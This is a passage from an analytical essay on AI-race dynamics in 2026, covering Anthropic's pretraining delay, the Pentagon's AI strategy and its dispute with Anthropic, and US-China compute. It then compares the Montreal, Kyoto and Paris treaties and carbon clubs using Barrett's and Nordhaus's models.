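Siegler lists less flattering explanations for the restraint of summer 2026. The leading companies might have wanted to shut out smaller rivals, limit spending before selling shares, or cope with a shortage of compute. A shortage could help explain why a company would restrict a large model that is expensive to run, and Microsoft's late deliveries suggest that capacity was tight. It is a much weaker explanation for why OpenAI would cancel a model that failed alignment tests and then release another. Saving money is also a doubtful motive for Anthropic, given how much cash it had. Holding back one's own model doesn't shut out rivals, though persuading a government to require expensive tests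 might.

### A delay of six weeks

In November 2026 Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, as Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from an enormous body of data. Amodei's main reasons, in the passage reproduced by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, were better protection for the model's weights (the numbers a thief would need to copy it) and better alignment. He said that no security or safety incident had prompted the delay.

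Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is about half of a three-month gap. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) reports that his group's modelling suggests the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate.

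The two men are measuring different things. Anthropic's researchers keep working during the six weeks, so they should have better methods when pretraining starts, and the model will make up much of the lost time. Two or three days out of 42 is 5 to 7 per cent. But if the model does make up that time, Anthropic also sacrifices less than six weeks' progress. It may lose a good deal of revenue if the model goes on sale six weeks late, but much less ground in research.

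The same essay describes a second measure that sounds smaller but could matter more. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. Lifland estimates that if the company did this throughout the period when AI takes over AI research, full automation of that research would arrive about two weeks later, and AI able to do nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. The wait has a larger effect because it recurs with every new model, delaying the help each one gives in building the next. His estimates depend on a forecasting model with wide uncertainty, and his group wants a far longer slowdown than Anthropic does.

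Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, notes that the announcement came less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading. A cynic could say that the company waited until it had the investors' money, but by then the announcement could also lower its share price. A month earlier, Mowshowitz had concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would not slow frontier development on its own, and that it expected to lose to its rivals unless it used AI to improve its own AI, which the company calls "closing the loop". The delay is more than the prospectus had led him to expect, but small enough to be consistent with it.

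Competition can't explain this choice, since it pushed the other way, but safety may not explain all of it. The stated reasons look sound if the chips for the training run were ready in November and Anthropic used them for something else. If the chips were late, though, Anthropic gave up very little by delaying. Anthropic could settle the matter by publishing the original schedule, which could be checked by the outside experts it has embedded as evaluators with roughly an employee's access.

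### Whether safe conduct pays

Amodei argues more broadly that competition can be made to promote safety. In a "Race to the Top", a company shows that a responsible practice is possible, and rivals copy it because they would otherwise lose staff, customers or public esteem. He distinguishes this from hurrying to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. A "Race to the Top" would change the payoffs in the first table of this reference by making it less profitable to go fast while others are careful.

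Amodei's main evidence comes from hiring. Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, and he writes that many of them joined because of one of its responsible practices. He asks these recruits to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done so, he writes, the other companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice. He says that customers and the media sometimes have the same effect. He also says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission.

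This account comes from the head of the company it flatters. He doesn't name the practices or the rivals, or say how often it worked, and rivals who became interested in a practice may not have adopted it. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) likes the idea but notes that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic have a reason to praise whatever Anthropic is known for, so rivals may overestimate how much recruits care. That overestimate might still make the rivals safer. His more serious objection is that Anthropic influences others most when it leads, and to lead it must build more powerful AI faster. Amodei concedes that tension, but Mowshowitz thinks the standard at the "top" is still far too low to justify building faster.

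Customers probably reward some kinds of safety and not others. CNAS expects businesses and governments to be more cautious than consumers, who know less about the risks and bear only part of them. Anthropic sells mainly to businesses and software developers, so it may face more of this pressure than most AI companies. But a business worries first about leaks and mistakes that hurt it. It has much less reason to pay extra for a lower chance of a pandemic or of losing control of AI altogether. And when an AI company uses a model only internally, to build its next one, that model has no customers who could object.

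Even cautious customers may dislike an AI company's restraint when it limits what they can do. In February 2026, President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to allow every lawful military use.

Safety policies are probably the best example of imitation. Anthropic published the first of the well-known ones in September 2023, OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. This sequence is consistent with a race to the top, but governments were also pressing for such policies, and sixteen companies promised to publish them at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. It is therefore hard to say how much came from rivalry over staff and reputation. The later clauses about careless competitors show that companies can also respond to one another by lowering their standards.

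Confirming the claim would require dated records showing that a company lost recruits or contracts because it lacked a particular practice and then adopted it, with no new law or accident to explain the change. It would also help to know whether practices that job candidates asked about spread faster than those they ignored. The hardest and most useful test would be a practice that slows a company down, such as a 14-day wait before using its best model for research. Publishing a policy takes little effort and testing a product for lies pleases customers, but the wait delays research without pleasing customers. If OpenAI or Google voluntarily adopted the same wait and kept to it while a rival was ahead, that would be good evidence for Amodei's view.

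## What governments and armed forces have done

Governments buy AI as well as regulate it, so they can reward or punish developers directly. The US defence awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI are together worth at most $800 million, about 0.1 per cent of what Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to spend on capital projects this year. These awards are only part of American military spending on AI, some of which is secret, but they suggest that the armed forces are not the main funders of the AI race. The terms and threats that come with the money may matter more to developers than the money itself.

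### The Pentagon's strategy of January 2026

The Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, issued a six-page AI strategy on 9 January as a memorandum from the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth. He writes that military AI will be a race "for the foreseeable future" and that "speed wins". He tells the department to accept that moving too slowly is more dangerous than "imperfect alignment".

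Hegseth does not estimate either risk. He also may not be using "alignment" as AI researchers do. In a large organisation the word can mean getting every office to agree, and the passage is mostly about how quickly the military adopts AI.

Hegseth's other instructions are clearer. Staff must be able to use the newest commercial models within 30 days of public release, and a supplier's ability to meet that deadline will be a main criterion for future purchases. A "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly can waive any requirement not set by law. He lists testing and certification among the possible barriers, and wants officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war".

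The strategy also sets up seven projects, each with one leader, monthly progress reports and six months to produce a first demonstration. One develops AI agents to help run battles, from planning a campaign to striking targets. Another is meant to turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years". A third, GenAI.mil, gives commercial models to the department's three million staff. Officials will rank these and other AI projects by speed and impact, and military exercises that make no real use of AI may lose funding.

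The 30 days start only when the model goes on sale, so the rule doesn't directly shorten a developer's own safety tests. But it leaves the military little time for its own tests. Testers reportedly needed two months, twice as long, to find some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities. The rule may also favour companies that release new models often.

However, most of the strategy is about using AI widely, and very little is about building more powerful models. Hegseth expects private companies to do that and plans to draw on the hundreds of billions of dollars they are investing.

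The rest of the department has started to follow. In the Department of the Air Force's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, the Air Force secretary tells every leader to "dismantle barriers" and get AI to its users. Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that DOD was introducing frontier models adapted for military use by September 2026. The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* notes that both congressional armed services committees, in their versions of the 2026 defence bill, also wanted rules for governing AI and teams to oversee and assess models.

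### The dispute with Anthropic

In his strategy, Hegseth also ordered officials to put the words "any lawful use" into every AI services contract within 180 days. The department had been asking Anthropic for such a clause since the autumn of 2025. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sets out the undisputed facts in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

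Anthropic's terms for military users already allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which machines kill without a human decision. These limits were only contractual, because Anthropic couldn't see how the military used its model, Claude, or block particular uses. The department had given Anthropic a top-secret clearance while these limits were in force.

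Anthropic agreed to drop most of its remaining restrictions but kept these two. Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to kill without supervision, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible. He offered to help the department move to another supplier if it wanted one.

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth told Amodei that Anthropic's concerns were "understandable", but that plenty of other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. Otherwise he would declare it a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that might spy on the military or sabotage its systems. He also threatened to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without restrictions.

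Anthropic refused. About an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth then applied the label and banned defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to the military.

The ban on contractors threatened Anthropic much more than the loss of its own two-year agreement, which was worth at most $25 million a quarter, or about 0.2 per cent of its revenue in the second quarter of 2026. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records the company's evidence that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars.

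The department had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached opposite conclusions. On 27 August the federal court in California found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism. Government lawyers had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands. Their remaining argument was that they couldn't trust Anthropic. The judge found this hard to reconcile with the department's conduct. Just after the ban, officials were still negotiating a contract and telling Anthropic "we are very close here", and they later discussed working together on its Mythos model. She agreed, though, that the department could choose its own suppliers.

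On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the label under the other law, 2–1. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude so that it wouldn't do work the department considered necessary (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach" at the May hearing (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*).

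On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would agree. Morse expected this because, since 2018, the full court had reversed three major rulings that favoured the government.

The department didn't wait for the courts before moving its classified AI work off Anthropic's models. It had moved 90 per cent by 10 September and planned to move the rest by October, according to *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026). Other agencies were less keen to leave. *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that many of them wanted Mythos in June and were waiting for the White House to tell them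 whether they could use it.

The department has a serious case. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), which supported the government in court, argues that a company may refuse military business but can't expect to become part of military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". Voters can remove a president who misuses AI, but not a supplier. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, Anthropic replied in its request for a rehearing that the ruling exposes any American company to punishment for refusing what the Pentagon asks. Both could be right, since elected officials can have the final say on how a country fights without being free to ruin a company that declines to help.

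The case makes it more expensive for a company to keep a safety restriction that its rivals don't have. Anthropic's restrictions may not have prevented the uses it objected to, since the department could turn to more willing suppliers. But the dispute was about how the military may use AI, not how fast companies should develop it. Anthropic's record share sale in November also suggests that investors didn't expect the ban to do the company severe damage.

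### Keeping chips from a rival

The United States also tries to slow China down by restricting exports of the most advanced AI chips. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* estimates that these controls make computing about 60 per cent more expensive for Chinese companies. Chinese companies smuggle some chips and are trying to make more of their own. The chipmaker SMIC is still well behind, partly because only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that the best chip factories use.

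Anthropic wants tighter controls. It argues in its essay on 2028 that the United States is most likely to reach an understanding with China on safety if it keeps its lead in compute. Anthropic also has a commercial reason to hold this view, because it competes with the Chinese companies that the controls hold back.

The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces US export controls on China partly to a belief that whoever first builds something like AGI will win a lasting strategic advantage, and criticises that belief as zero-sum. The controls could make it safer for American companies to slow down, because China would have more trouble overtaking them. They could also convince Chinese leaders that the United States means to hold China back whatever China does, and give them another reason to build their own chips quickly.

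### Invoking China against a slowdown

In September 2026, after Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk had called for slower AI development, several American leaders replied that competition with China made this impossible. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said on 15 September that a moratorium would make the United States lose its competitive edge over China, and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, thought AI companies should be accountable for what they create, but said it was important to stay ahead of China. A few days earlier, the Pentagon's chief technology officer had dismissed an Anthropic researcher's widely shared warning about AI.

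Amodei also treats China as the main difficulty. He said the "toughest dilemma" in his proposal was that China might not slow down too, and he asked for tighter chip controls along with the slowdown.

Chinese commentators concluded that the two American camps wanted the same thing. Qi (2026) collected their replies in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* for the Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, said a leader who finds it harder to stay ahead "want[s] everyone else to slow down", but no company would really slow down itself. Li Yong, a trade researcher, called the safety warnings an excuse for companies whose huge investments had not yet given them an overwhelming lead. Zhou Mi, another trade researcher, blamed zero-sum thinking and said the major economies needed to coordinate. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said fear-mongering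 and "vicious competition" would hamper the global governance of AI.

Ma's prediction was a little too strong, because Anthropic delayed its next model by six weeks in November. These replies reveal little about what Chinese leaders think in private, and none of the four said whether China would slow down if the United States did. But they suggest that an American offer to slow down can easily look like a plan to stay ahead if it comes with tighter limits on China's chips. If the race is an assurance game, that suspicion could be enough to keep both sides racing.

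### Whether there is one race

Hegseth, Johnson and Bessent all talk as if the United States and China were in a single race that one of them will win. China's newest models give this view some support, since a country with no interest in the frontier would probably not have come so close to it. Qi cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which puts the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 per cent, and a JPMorgan analysis, which found that several free Chinese models came close to the American frontier this summer.

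Other observers think China is mainly after wide use of AI. According to a JPMorganChase report, the United States is betting that to win the AI competition it needs the most capable models, which would bring an unassailable strategic advantage, while China is betting on cheap models that are good enough, AI in factories and other physical systems, and exports that make much of the developing world depend on Chinese technology. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes China's approach both to government policy and to constraints on the industry.

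If Chinese companies concentrate on efficiency mainly because their government prefers it, American restraint would be fairly safe. But if the main reason is that they can't get enough chips, they might pursue superintelligence as soon as they had enough. The best test would be how they used a sudden increase in chip supply. Using most of the new chips to serve customers would support the first explanation, while putting them into much larger training runs would support the second.

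Wide adoption may also do harm. JPMorganChase expects it to bring China geopolitical leverage, and an army that uses ordinary AI everywhere might beat one with a slightly better model that few of its soldiers use. Hegseth seems to agree, since his strategy is also mostly about adoption. The American and Chinese governments may therefore be more alike than the contrast between them suggests. But competing to use AI is less dangerous in one respect, because it doesn't require either side to build a system that nobody knows how to control.

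These documents give some support to Werner's argument that talk of a race helps to create one. Hegseth's strategy refers to an "AI arms race", and Chinese commentators cite American speeches as proof that the United States wants to keep China down. Such statements probably make both sides more suspicious. It is much harder to show that China would have spent less on AI if American politicians had spoken more gently, because China would want AI anyway, since it is worth a great deal of money.

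### Whether the United States can afford to slow down

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Parrack (2026) accepts that China is a serious competitor but argues that the United States could still slow AI development. He argues that American models' lead of a few months matters less than the amount of compute behind them. The United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China. To slow development, the government could, for example, cap the compute that companies use for frontier research while letting them continue to sell and use AI.

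More compute speeds up research because scientists can run more experiments at once and increasingly use AI to do the work, but the speedup is less than proportional. Parrack estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast if their models are equally good. That speedup is close to the square root of the compute ratio. By that rule, a company with twice a rival's research compute would work about 1.4 times as fast.

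The United States could therefore match China's research with a small part of its compute and use the rest for other things, including safety and security. In the table, China has 1 unit of compute and the United States has 9. The second row is Parrack's own example.

| China's research | American research | Left over in China | Left over in the US | US advantage in what is left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
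| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 8.75 | 12 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 8.5 | 17 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 8 | 16 to 1 |

The remainder can run AI workers in the economy and, if necessary, in the armed forces. Parrack reasons that even if American and Chinese models were equally good, the United States could field several AI defenders for every attacker China used.

He also argues that a steadier pace might lose very little time, because haste has already set OpenAI back weeks or months through failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release. He adds that a slowdown would give American companies time to protect their models from spies, since a lead isn't worth much if China can quickly steal it. The extra time helps only if companies use it to improve their security.

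The nine-to-one figure is less certain than the table suggests. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap—but America's Real Advantage Lies Elsewhere* (2025) has a chart giving the United States 77 per cent of compute and China 12 per cent, a ratio of a little over six to one. With that ratio, the advantage in the second row would be about 12 to 1 instead of 17 to 1. That is still very large, so the argument doesn't depend on the exact number.

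It depends more on how each country uses its chips. Parrack first considers the objection that China might pool its compute while American companies keep theirs separate. If his typical Chinese company has less than about 29 per cent of the country's compute, a project that combined all of China's compute would have more than the leading American company. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, similarly argues that China needs only enough chips in one place to match the largest American training runs, not as many as the whole United States. China could perhaps keep up as American companies move to clusters of 300,000 to 500,000 chips, but that gets harder if a single model takes millions of chips by 2030, as CSIS expects on current trends. Pooling is therefore a bigger threat to an American slowdown now than it would be in a few years.

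Another objection is that export controls might fail while the United States is holding back. If China's compute grew 2.5-fold a year, roughly Epoch AI's estimate for growth in worldwide chip sales, it would reach the present American level in about two years and five months. American compute would keep growing too, so China would catch up only if its compute grew faster. The US government would probably have time to notice and speed up again, if it counted the chips China smuggled as well as those it bought.

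The United States might also slow down too much and lose its lead by accident. At 1.9 times China's speed, it could make up a three-month deficit in a little over three months. But Parrack's figure assumes that the two countries' models are equally good. If China were ahead, its better models would speed up its research, and the United States would take longer to catch up or might fail to. This seems the most serious of the three objections, because the problem is worst when AI does most of the work of improving AI, which is the situation that worries people most.

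Parrack calls his analysis preliminary, but others have reached similar conclusions. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* had already argued that the burden of safety rules is small compared with a tenfold lead in compute. At the company level, Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

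The argument answers Johnson's claim that any slowdown gives China the lead well, but it would do less to calm the race. Chinese leaders are unlikely to be reassured by a slowdown in American research if the United States also fields nine times as many AI workers, some of them in military roles.

### What secrecy hides

Public documents are good evidence of what leaders tell their staff and suppliers to do. Hegseth's strategy shows that he wants speed and will judge officials by it. The strategy is weaker evidence of what he believes about the danger, because he also wrote it for companies, Congress and foreign governments, and he has reasons to sound determined to all of them.

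Some of the projects it speeds up appear only in classified annexes, and the monthly progress reports go to senior officials, not the public. Outsiders therefore can't tell how often the department has waived a test, or whether doing so caused any accidents. Even ordinary contracts can be hard to obtain. The Intercept had to sue for records of the military's dealings with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI (Biddle, 2026, *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*).

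Lawsuits have been especially useful because they reveal where officials' actions differed from their public statements. Trump wrote of Anthropic's technology, "We don't need it, we don't want it", but records in the California case show that the department kept negotiating for it. Someone relying on his statement alone would have underestimated how much the military wanted the model. Statements by Guo and other Chinese spokesmen should also be read with caution, and they are much harder to check against internal records.

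## What ozone treaties, climate treaties and carbon prices achieved

Countries have faced collective-action problems over the ozone layer and the climate for about forty years, long enough to show what treaties, tariffs and permits can achieve. Each treaty had to be self-enforcing, meaning that every member had to find it worthwhile to comply without an outside authority forcing it to.

### Ten countries and a treaty that only three will join

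The economist Scott Barrett, who later ran the climate threshold games with Dannenberg, set out a theory of such treaties in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994). Readers need only arithmetic to follow the version in *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998).

Suppose ten identical countries each decide whether to cut their pollution. A country that cuts pays 5, and every country, including that one, gets a benefit of 2. A country that cuts alone loses 3, so none does. If all ten cut, each pays 5 and gets 20, a net gain of 15.

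Now suppose some of them sign a treaty. Barrett assumes that members do whatever is best for them as a group and keep their word. If only two sign, cutting would bring each of them 4 at a cost of 5, so they don't cut. If three sign, cutting brings each of them 6 at a cost of 5, so they cut and each gains 1. None of the three leaves, because the other two would then stop cutting and the one that left would get 0 instead of 1.

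A fourth country already gets 6 without paying anything. If it joined, it would get 8 but pay 5, which leaves 3. It stays out, and so would any later country, because joining always costs a country 5 and brings it only 2 more.

| Members | Gain to each member | Gain to each outsider | Total for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 6 | 45 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 | 60 |
| 9 | 13 | 18 | 135 |
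| 10 | 15 | – | 150 |

All ten countries could sign and threaten to scrap the treaty if anyone left, but the threat wouldn't be believable, because after one departure the other nine would still gain 13 each by carrying on and nothing by stopping. Barrett shows that a believable threat always exists when there are only two countries, but with more, whether one exists depends on the costs and benefits.

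In this version of the model, the number of countries that join is the smallest whole number greater than the cost of a cut divided by its benefit to one country. Here the ratio is 5 divided by 2, or 2.5, so three countries join. If a cut cost 19, the ratio would be 9.5 and all ten would join, but each would pay 19 to get 20, for a total gain of 10. If all ten made the cuts that cost 5, the total gain would be 150. Barrett concludes that treaties attract nearly everyone only when there is little to gain from them.

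A charge on outsiders can change this. Staying out is worth 3 more than joining, so a charge above 3 makes joining worthwhile for any country, however many have already joined. If all ten join, nobody pays it. But the members must be willing to impose it, which is easier if it doesn't hurt them too.

Barrett acknowledges that real countries differ, and he says little about treaties that achieve partial cooperation. Real treaties can also require smaller cuts, an option the example leaves out, and a treaty that requires very little can have almost 200 members.

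### Why the ozone treaty worked

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were once common in refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans. In the upper atmosphere, they release chlorine that destroys the ozone protecting people from ultraviolet light. Twenty-four countries negotiated the Montreal Protocol in 1987 to limit CFCs. The first version required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s, and later amendments banned them. *Accounting for unintended consequences of resource policy* dates the end of CFCs to 1995 in developed countries and 2010 in the rest of the world.

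The countries that used the most CFCs had a lot to gain from a ban. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in 1988 that the protocol would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it benefits of about $3.6 trillion by 2165, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. Even if no other country had acted, an American ban would have been worth about $1.4 trillion. Estimates that run to 2165 are rough, but the benefits would have exceeded the costs even if the costs had been many times higher. Barrett thinks every industrial country would have wanted to ban these chemicals even if no other country did. In the ten-country example, this is like a cut that costs less than 2, which each country would make without a treaty.

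Substitutes kept down the cost of phasing out CFCs. A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and they could expect to sell the replacements. DuPont, the largest producer, announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs.

The harder problem was bringing in poorer countries and keeping factories from moving to countries outside the treaty. Members agreed not to trade CFCs with non-members, or buy products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators, from them. A country that stayed out would therefore lose suppliers and customers. This is the charge on outsiders in Barrett's theory, and members gave up fairly little trade by imposing it because most of the big markets had already joined.

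Poorer countries also got more time to switch and, from 1990, a fund to pay the extra cost. China joined the treaty in 1991 and India in 1992, after the other members had agreed to the fund. According to the treaty's Ozone Secretariat, the members agreed in November 2026 on $695 million for the fund for 2027 to 2029, of which $335 million was left over from earlier years.

Every country in the world eventually joined. The Secretariat says that they have now phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances.

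### How much of the recovery the treaty explains

The size of the ozone hole over Antarctica in a single year is a poor measure of success, because it depends heavily on the weather. The 2025 hole was one of the weakest in more than two decades. At its worst, 36.7 million tonnes of ozone were missing, compared with an average of 50.1 million between 1990 and 2010, according to the World Meteorological Organization's ozone bulletin (WMO, 2026). The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. American government scientists attributed this to unusually strong winds around Antarctica, which trapped the cold air in which ozone breaks down. One of them estimated that the hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals were still at their 2000 peak (NOAA, 2026). That is roughly 10 to 20 per cent of the hole's average area of 9.6 million square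 miles.

Eos' *Repairing the ozone layer may take longer than expected* gives the official forecast that ozone will return to its 1980 level by 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over Antarctica. According to the University of Maryland's *High Emissions from Feedstocks and Aged Equipment are Delaying Ozone Recovery*, scientists in 2006 expected ozone-depleting chemicals over Antarctica to return to their earlier level by 2049, but by 2022 they expected this to take 17 years longer. The forecast changed partly because models improved and partly because of leaks that nobody had allowed for.

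Some of those leaks come from an exemption. The treaty lets factories make ozone-depleting chemicals as raw materials for other products, including the gases that replaced CFCs. Its drafters allowed this because they assumed that only 0.5 per cent would escape and that production would decline. Production has grown instead, and about 3.6 per cent escapes. Reimann et al. (2026) estimate that these leaks could delay the ozone layer's recovery outside the polar regions by about seven years if nothing changes.

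Cheating has been a smaller problem, and scientists detected the best-known case by measuring the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising for several years, although countries reported making almost none. Using measurements from South Korea and Japan, scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down, and emissions fell again. But the members still disagree about how far to rely on such measurements. At their 2026 meeting they discussed a similar gap between reported and observed emissions of another gas, HFC-23, but agreed only to ask for more research and encourage countries to share data. They could not agree on how to run new monitoring stations.

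The ban clearly reduced the chemicals, but it is harder to say how much of it countries would have adopted without a treaty. The United States had already banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. The economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler argued in 1997 that the cuts many countries made in the late 1980s were about what each would have chosen in its own interest. If they and Barrett are right, the treaty deserves less credit for the rich countries' early cuts than for bringing in countries such as China and India and stopping production from moving elsewhere. The threat of trade restrictions probably helped, but since everyone joined, there is no comparison group of countries that didn't face it.

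The treaty was also easy to extend. Many companies replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which don't harm ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016, members meeting in Kigali, Rwanda, agreed to reduce HFCs as well. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026). The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) cites an estimate that the amendment will avoid 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100.

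### What Kyoto asked for and who stayed out

Carbon dioxide was much harder to limit, because almost every part of the economy produced it and there were no cheap substitutes for coal and oil in the 1990s. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set targets only for richer countries, so China and India joined without any. In its first period, from 2008 to 2012, 35 countries committed to cutting emissions by an average of 5 per cent from their 1990 level, according to lecture notes by the economist Bård Harstad (*Free-riding, Participation, Coalitions*).

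The United States signed the Kyoto Protocol but never ratified it. The Senate had voted 95–0 against any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy or leave developing countries without commitments. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein later compared the costs and benefits of Kyoto and the Montreal Protocol for the United States. For Kyoto, he used estimates by the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer of $325 billion in costs and $12 billion in benefits. A country expecting such a loss would stay out unless it faced a large enough penalty for doing so, and Kyoto had no trade restrictions on non-members.

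Kyoto's rules set a strict penalty for missing a target, but it did little to keep members committed. A member that missed its target had to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus another 30 per cent, and lost the right to sell emissions permits. But a country could escape the penalty by leaving, and Canada, which was far above its target, announced in 2011 that it would do so. Japan and Russia stayed in but refused to take targets for the second period.

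The countries that stayed bound by their Kyoto Protocol targets mostly met them, some by buying permits from others. This is weak evidence that the treaty worked, because emissions in Russia and eastern Europe had collapsed with their heavy industry after 1990, before countries negotiated the targets.

In *Kyoto and the Carbon Footprint of Nations* (2012), Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr tried to isolate the Kyoto Protocol's effect by comparing countries that had targets with countries that did not. They found that the targets reduced domestic emissions by about 7 per cent in the countries that accepted them. But these countries' carbon footprints, which include the emissions from making their imports, did not fall. At least some of the pollution seems to have moved abroad, the kind of shift that the Montreal Protocol's trade rules were meant to prevent.

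### What Paris changed

The Paris Agreement of 2015 attracted almost every country by letting each write its own pledge. The agreement requires governments to submit a new pledge every five years and report their progress, but not to meet their targets. A committee of experts can help a country that falls behind but can't punish it. Iran, Libya and Yemen never ratified the agreement. The United States left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026.

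Every year, the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) compares the pledges with the emissions cuts needed. Its 2026 summary, which the blog Desdemona Despair reproduced in *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), puts global greenhouse gas emissions in 2025 at 58.4 billion tonnes. The table shows how far countries' new pledges would cut emissions from that level, and the cuts that would allow warming to return to 1.5°C by 2100 after a period above it.

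| | Cut under the new pledges | Cut needed |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 5–8% | 18% |
| By 2035 | 11–15% | 45% |

UNEP expects 2.8°C of warming by 2100 under governments' current policies. Their pledges would lower that to 2.6°C, according to Eco-Business' *Countries' climate plans point to 2.6°C*.

When governments adopted the agreement, UNEP expected 3 to 3.5°C of warming, and it credits the agreement with a key role in lowering that projection, according to *By the end of the century, the planet will be 2.8°C warmer* (Balkan Green Energy News, 2025). The projection for current policies has fallen by 0.2 to 0.7°C since then, but not all of that is real progress. It dropped from 3.1 to 2.8°C between the 2024 and 2025 reports, partly because of changes in method, according to UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025, Key Messages* (2025). The same document estimates that the American withdrawal will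 add back about 0.1°C.

The Paris Agreement's effect is very hard to separate from everything else that happened after 2015. Almost every country joined, so there are hardly any non-members to compare them with. Solar and wind power also grew faster than even the most optimistic forecasts, and governments had been subsidising both for years before Paris. The agreement may have encouraged them to continue, and its regular deadlines give campaigners something to hold governments to. But a country that would have built solar farms anyway could include them in its pledge. It seems fair to credit Paris with some of the improvement, but nobody has shown that it caused most of it.

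### A club with a tariff

In the Foreign Affairs article *How to Fix Failing Global Climate Accords* (2020), Nordhaus blamed the failings of the Kyoto and Paris agreements on their voluntary design. He had already proposed an alternative in *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015). Countries in a club would all charge at least an agreed price for each tonne of carbon dioxide, through a tax or a permit system. They would also put a tariff of a few per cent on all imports from non-members.

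He first considers what countries would do without a club. If damage is proportional to the size of an economy, a country with a tenth of the world's output suffers a tenth of the harm from its own emissions. If a tonne of emissions does $25 of damage worldwide, the best carbon price for that country acting alone is $2.50 a tonne. Given the actual sizes of the world's economies, the average price would be about 12 per cent of the best price for the world as a whole.

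Nordhaus then divided the world into 15 regions and calculated which would join at different carbon prices and tariffs. With no tariff, none did.

| Carbon price per tonne | Cut in emissions if every region joins | Effect of the tariff |
|---|---|---|
| $12.50 | 9% | 3% is enough for all the possible gains |
| $25 | 18% | 3% is enough for all the possible gains |
| $50 | 36% | 5% is enough for nearly all the possible gains |
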